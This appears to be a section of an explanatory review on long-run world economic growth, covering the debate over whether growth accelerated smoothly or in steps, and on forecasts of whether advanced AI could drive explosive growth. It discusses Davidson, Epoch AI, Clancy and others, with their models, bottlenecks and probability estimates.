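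A later fit combines smooth and stepwise acceleration. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found that world population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE and then gradually accelerated. Around 1693 it switched to a much steeper hyperbolic path, and growth roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the switch to industry and fossil fuels, but 1693 is early for that. As Garfinkel notes, coal didn't matter much until the nineteenth century, and historians attribute much of the earlier surge to potatoes, maize and other crops from the Americas. This fit can't settle the dispute either, because its figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which draws on McEvedy and Jones.

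### Room for another acceleration

If growth has accelerated in steps, it could do so again. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier steps, in which each new mode of growth had a doubling time roughly 150 to 240 times shorter than the one before. Another step of similar size would shorten the doubling time from 6.3 years to about two weeks. The date of that step is much less certain. Hanson's estimates ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on what he assumed the modes have in common. He also had only two economic transitions to extrapolate from, plus an earlier one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies.

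Garfinkel more modestly thought that the growth rate's two past jumps were enough on their own to put the probability of at least one more above 50%, though the exact figure depends on one's starting assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts in the Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* that a stepwise history would undermine Roodman's extrapolation. He considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable replacement, but a weaker one because there is no strong reason to expect the steps to follow a regular pattern.

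Growth between steps need not be exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) studied total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In its model, productivity rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found that the data favoured constant amounts. If that is right, the percentage growth rate of productivity slowly falls until another step raises it.

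The choice between smooth and stepwise growth therefore affects the default forecast. In Roodman's equation, a large economy keeps accelerating unless something interferes, so the slowdown since the 1960s needs a special explanation. In a stepwise model, steady or slowing growth is normal between steps. Another acceleration would need a new cause, and past growth rates are little help in predicting when one might arise.

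## From growth history to forecasts of AI-driven growth

Tom Davidson thought advanced AI could be such a new cause, but he didn't think anyone could use Roodman's model to work out when to expect it. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he asked whether explosive growth, which he defined as GWP growth of more than 30% a year, might occur before 2100. At 30% a year, the world economy would double every two to three years.

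### Why Roodman's model cannot date transformative AI

Some readers of Roodman's work reasoned that explosive growth was likely within decades and that only transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic effect would at least match that of the industrial revolution, could cause it. They concluded that transformative AI was likely within decades. In Roodman's fitted model, the median first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

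That date, like the 2047 median, depends on the model's prediction of about 7% growth in 2020. World growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years, and income per person in the richest economies was growing by about 2%. The growth rate has to double 1.8 times to get from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to get from 7% to 24%. Starting at 7% therefore skips half the doublings between 2% and 24%, and it skips the slower half, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

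The rule that 1/g falls by B every year shows how much this matters. Growth reaches 30% when 1/g has fallen to 1/0.30, which takes

years to 30% growth = (1/B) × (1/g − 1/0.30)

| Growth in 2020 | Years to 30% growth, by the rule (B = 0.55) | Davidson's median year of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the model's prediction) | 20 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | About 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | 2110 or later |

The rule only approximates Davidson's simulations. For the 2% case, multiplying the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step gave 2110, and a different correction gave dates between 2120 and 2140. Davidson warned that such adjustments could overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow, but he still trusted the adjusted forecasts more than the original.

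Growth since then has supported him. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and grew by less than 7% even in the rebound of 2021. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put growth in 2024 at 3.3% in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). *IMF: Global Growth Down to 3.1%* (Hou, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, gives the IMF's latest figures as 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026. If growth had started at 7% in 2020 and followed the hyperbolic rule, it would now be about 9%. If it instead follows the rule from 3.1% in 2026, it will reach 30% in about 2079.

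Davidson's more basic objection was that the model effectively assumes an output-bottlenecked population, his term for one that would grow if there were more output to support it. Since the demographic transition, extra output has made people richer rather than more numerous. This objection would hold even if the model had predicted recent growth correctly. Roodman's equations can produce hyperbolic growth with a fixed population, but only with more extreme parameter values that fit the past century badly.

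Advanced AI could make the assumption true again, as Scott Alexander had suggested. Roodman's equation might describe growth after that point, but it can't predict when that point will come because it assumes the feedback is already working.

### How one theory fits both acceleration and steady growth

Davidson relied mainly on semi-endogenous growth models to ask how AI would affect growth. In these models, research produces technology with diminishing returns, so steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. In the long run, technology is proportional to research effort raised to some power r. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, use American data to put r at about 0.32. At that value, doubling technology requires roughly nine times as much research effort, and 4% annual growth in research effort produces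 about 1.3% annual growth in technology.

While the feedback between people and ideas lasted, the number of people with ideas grew faster and faster, so economic growth accelerated. The feedback broke down in richer countries from about 1880. Research effort still grew at a roughly constant percentage rate, but because of diminishing returns, this produced steady growth. This is also why growth isn't much faster than in 1880, even though the population is much larger.

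Davidson gave this kind of model about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for modern growth. Without advanced AI, such a model implies a slowdown, because population growth is falling and the number of researchers can't keep rising at the old rate. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson estimated a roughly 40% chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years.

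### What changes if AI can do all the work

At present, extra machines soon run out of people to use them. Davidson gives the example of laptops. The first billion go to the people who benefit most, but once there are ten billion, another billion hardly raise output. If AI could do anything a person can do with a laptop, this limit would disappear. In the simplest version, output depends only on capital, which now includes AI workers, and on technology:

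Y = A × K

Here A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and K is the amount of capital. If the economy invests a share s of its output, capital grows by s × A × K a year, or at a rate of s × A, ignoring wear and tear. Suppose $100 of capital produces $40 a year and the economy invests a quarter of that output. Capital then grows by 10% a year. If better technology raises output to $80, capital grows by 20%, and at $120 it grows by 30%.

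This economy grows exponentially if technology is constant, but its growth rate keeps rising if technology keeps improving. AI systems would also do the research, so more output would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and still more output. Davidson saw this as the old feedback between people and ideas, with AI systems replacing people.

Erdil and Besiroglu tested how much accelerating growth depends on the assumption that doubling capital exactly doubles output. They replaced capital, K, with K^β, where a β below 1 allows for inputs such as land that investment can't easily increase. Doubling both capital and research effort eventually multiplies output by 2^(β + r), so growth accelerates whenever β + r exceeds 1. With r at 0.32, this happens for any β above 0.68.

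The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises both this review and Davidson's report for relying on a knife-edge result, which holds only at one exact value. This criticism applies to the simplest model with constant technology, where a β slightly below 1 ends sustained growth, but it applies less once research is included, because a wide range of values then produces acceleration. The think tank's stronger objection is that r, the return on research, may not stay at 0.32. It expects r to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. No data can rule this out, because nobody has observed research effort expanding nearly as fast as these models imply.

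Another argument does not depend on technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for investment in AI workers and machines alone to produce 30% growth. They assumed that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which at the hardware prices they used would cost about $15,000 per worker. Explosive growth would then require the economy to invest about 20% of its output, a normal rate. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, the economy would have to invest all of its output. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take less than a decade. The estimate leaves out the cost of the robots that physical work would require.

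### The argument from ignorance and Davidson's estimate

Davidson also offered an argument to people who distrust all growth models. Like Garfinkel, he thought that past increases in the growth rate made another one plausible, and that people who can't explain those increases shouldn't treat 120 years of steady growth as proof that the rate won't rise again. This argument still holds if growth rose in steps, but it gives no date or mechanism for the next increase.

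Economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100. However, the survey gave them growth data only for the twentieth century and included no questions about advanced AI.

In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. His central estimates were higher, at about 30% in the full report and 25% in the summary. He based the probability of AI arriving in time on forecasts of AI, not on the history of output.

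### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, considered 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise had a precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on the ancient starting rate, which may have been close to zero, whereas the increase of about three percentage points is clear. Davidson partly accepted this, but replied that someone in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds.

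Jones's main concern was bottlenecks, meaning that growth is limited by what people still want but cannot easily produce. In 2018, one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Such advances now add little to total output because food has become cheap and farming has shrunk to a few percent of the economy. Similarly, self-driving cars would replace drivers but wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

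The economist Matt Clancy made a related argument from history in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed daily life, but American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. Clancy explained this with a model in which inventing new technology requires many different tasks, all essential. Each task takes 1% more work every year as ideas get harder to find. Automation takes over 1% of the tasks every year, which frees 1% of the workers to help with the rest. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays steady despite constant automation.

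Growth becomes explosive in this model only if automation speeds up greatly or eventually covers every task. Besiroglu agreed that at least one was probably necessary, but thought AI could do both. Engineers had to design each earlier machine, which automated a small piece of work and often required costly changes elsewhere. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and people could buy more computing power for it.

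How much the unautomated tasks would limit output depends on how easily people can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when no substitution is possible. If people still do a fraction f of tasks and AI makes the rest practically free, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

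| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks left to people | A quarter left | A tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 1/3 | 3 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 16 times | 100 times |
| 2/3 | 8 times | 64 times | 1,000 times |

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, but the elasticity between individual tasks under advanced AI might be quite different. The table also assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson, using an elasticity of 2/3, got a fourfold increase. Neither figure applies if workers move, in which case output in this model at least doubles.

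These are one-off gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A hundredfold increase over 17 years is about 30% growth a year, but over 40 years it is 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought automation was unlikely to take much longer than 30 to 40 years, and that growth would be concentrated near the end, when AI removed the last bottlenecks. They also noted that AI would not be free. All the computing hardware in the world at the time could perhaps have run 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce.

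Clancy doubted that automation would be fast, because he expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, professions require licences, and some customers want a human performer or teacher. Besiroglu replied that researchers could run many experiments at once, replace some with simulations, and design the rest better. Clancy found these answers possible but speculative. He argued that the obstacles together would slow automation, even if each one could be overcome.

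Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine such counterarguments individually, including regulation, unreliable AI and limited resources, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Several small risks can still add up to a large chance that at least one of them prevents it, although one can't simply multiply the probabilities because the risks are correlated. Overall, they estimated that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. In the debate, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance, and Clancy 10% to 20%, that growth would run at ten times the normal rate for at least a decade. All three estimates assume that such AI exists, whereas Davidson's 10% includes the chance that it never arrives.

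### From ancient output to measured AI progress

Of these arguments, the analogy with earlier feedback between people and ideas relies most on the long-run record, and it loses much of its support if growth before 1700 didn't accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu also used the record to estimate how often new bottlenecks appear. Growth rose about thirtyfold from early farming until slower population growth became a constraint. From this single case, they estimated a 40% chance that another bottleneck would stop the next tenfold rise. They lowered that estimate after finding that land and energy would allow output to expand at least fiftyfold, even if neither were used more efficiently.

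Calculating the cost of an AI worker requires only the price of computing and an estimate of how much computing the brain does, not data from ancient history. In arguing for rapid automation, Besiroglu likewise drew on the computing power used to train AI systems, which had been doubling every six months. Clancy pointed out that this increase had not yet accelerated economic growth.

Later models have developed the computing-based approach. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, links investment to computing power, computing power to the share of tasks that AI can automate, and automation to output through a semi-endogenous growth model. Also in 2025, Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought distinguished three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress: improving AI software, designing better chips and producing more of them. Neither approach relies on estimates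 of the size of the economy in 10,000 BCE. But GATE still depends on assumptions about how much computing each task requires and how well tasks substitute for one another, so measurements of AI progress don't settle the dispute over bottlenecks.

In a 2025 article, the economist Daron Acemoglu started instead from the share of work that current AI could affect and the savings on each task. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. His estimate is for a world in which AI takes over a small part of the work, rather than one with full automation.

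Economic statistics could eventually show which path the world is on. Davidson describes seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to American data up to 2014, looking for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it was about a century away. These results predate modern AI, and Davidson thought they counted mainly against explosive growth before 2040. Hou reports that, according to the IMF's October 2026 outlook, investment in AI was supporting demand around the world, but it was not yet clear whether it would also raise productivity. The IMF forecast American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.
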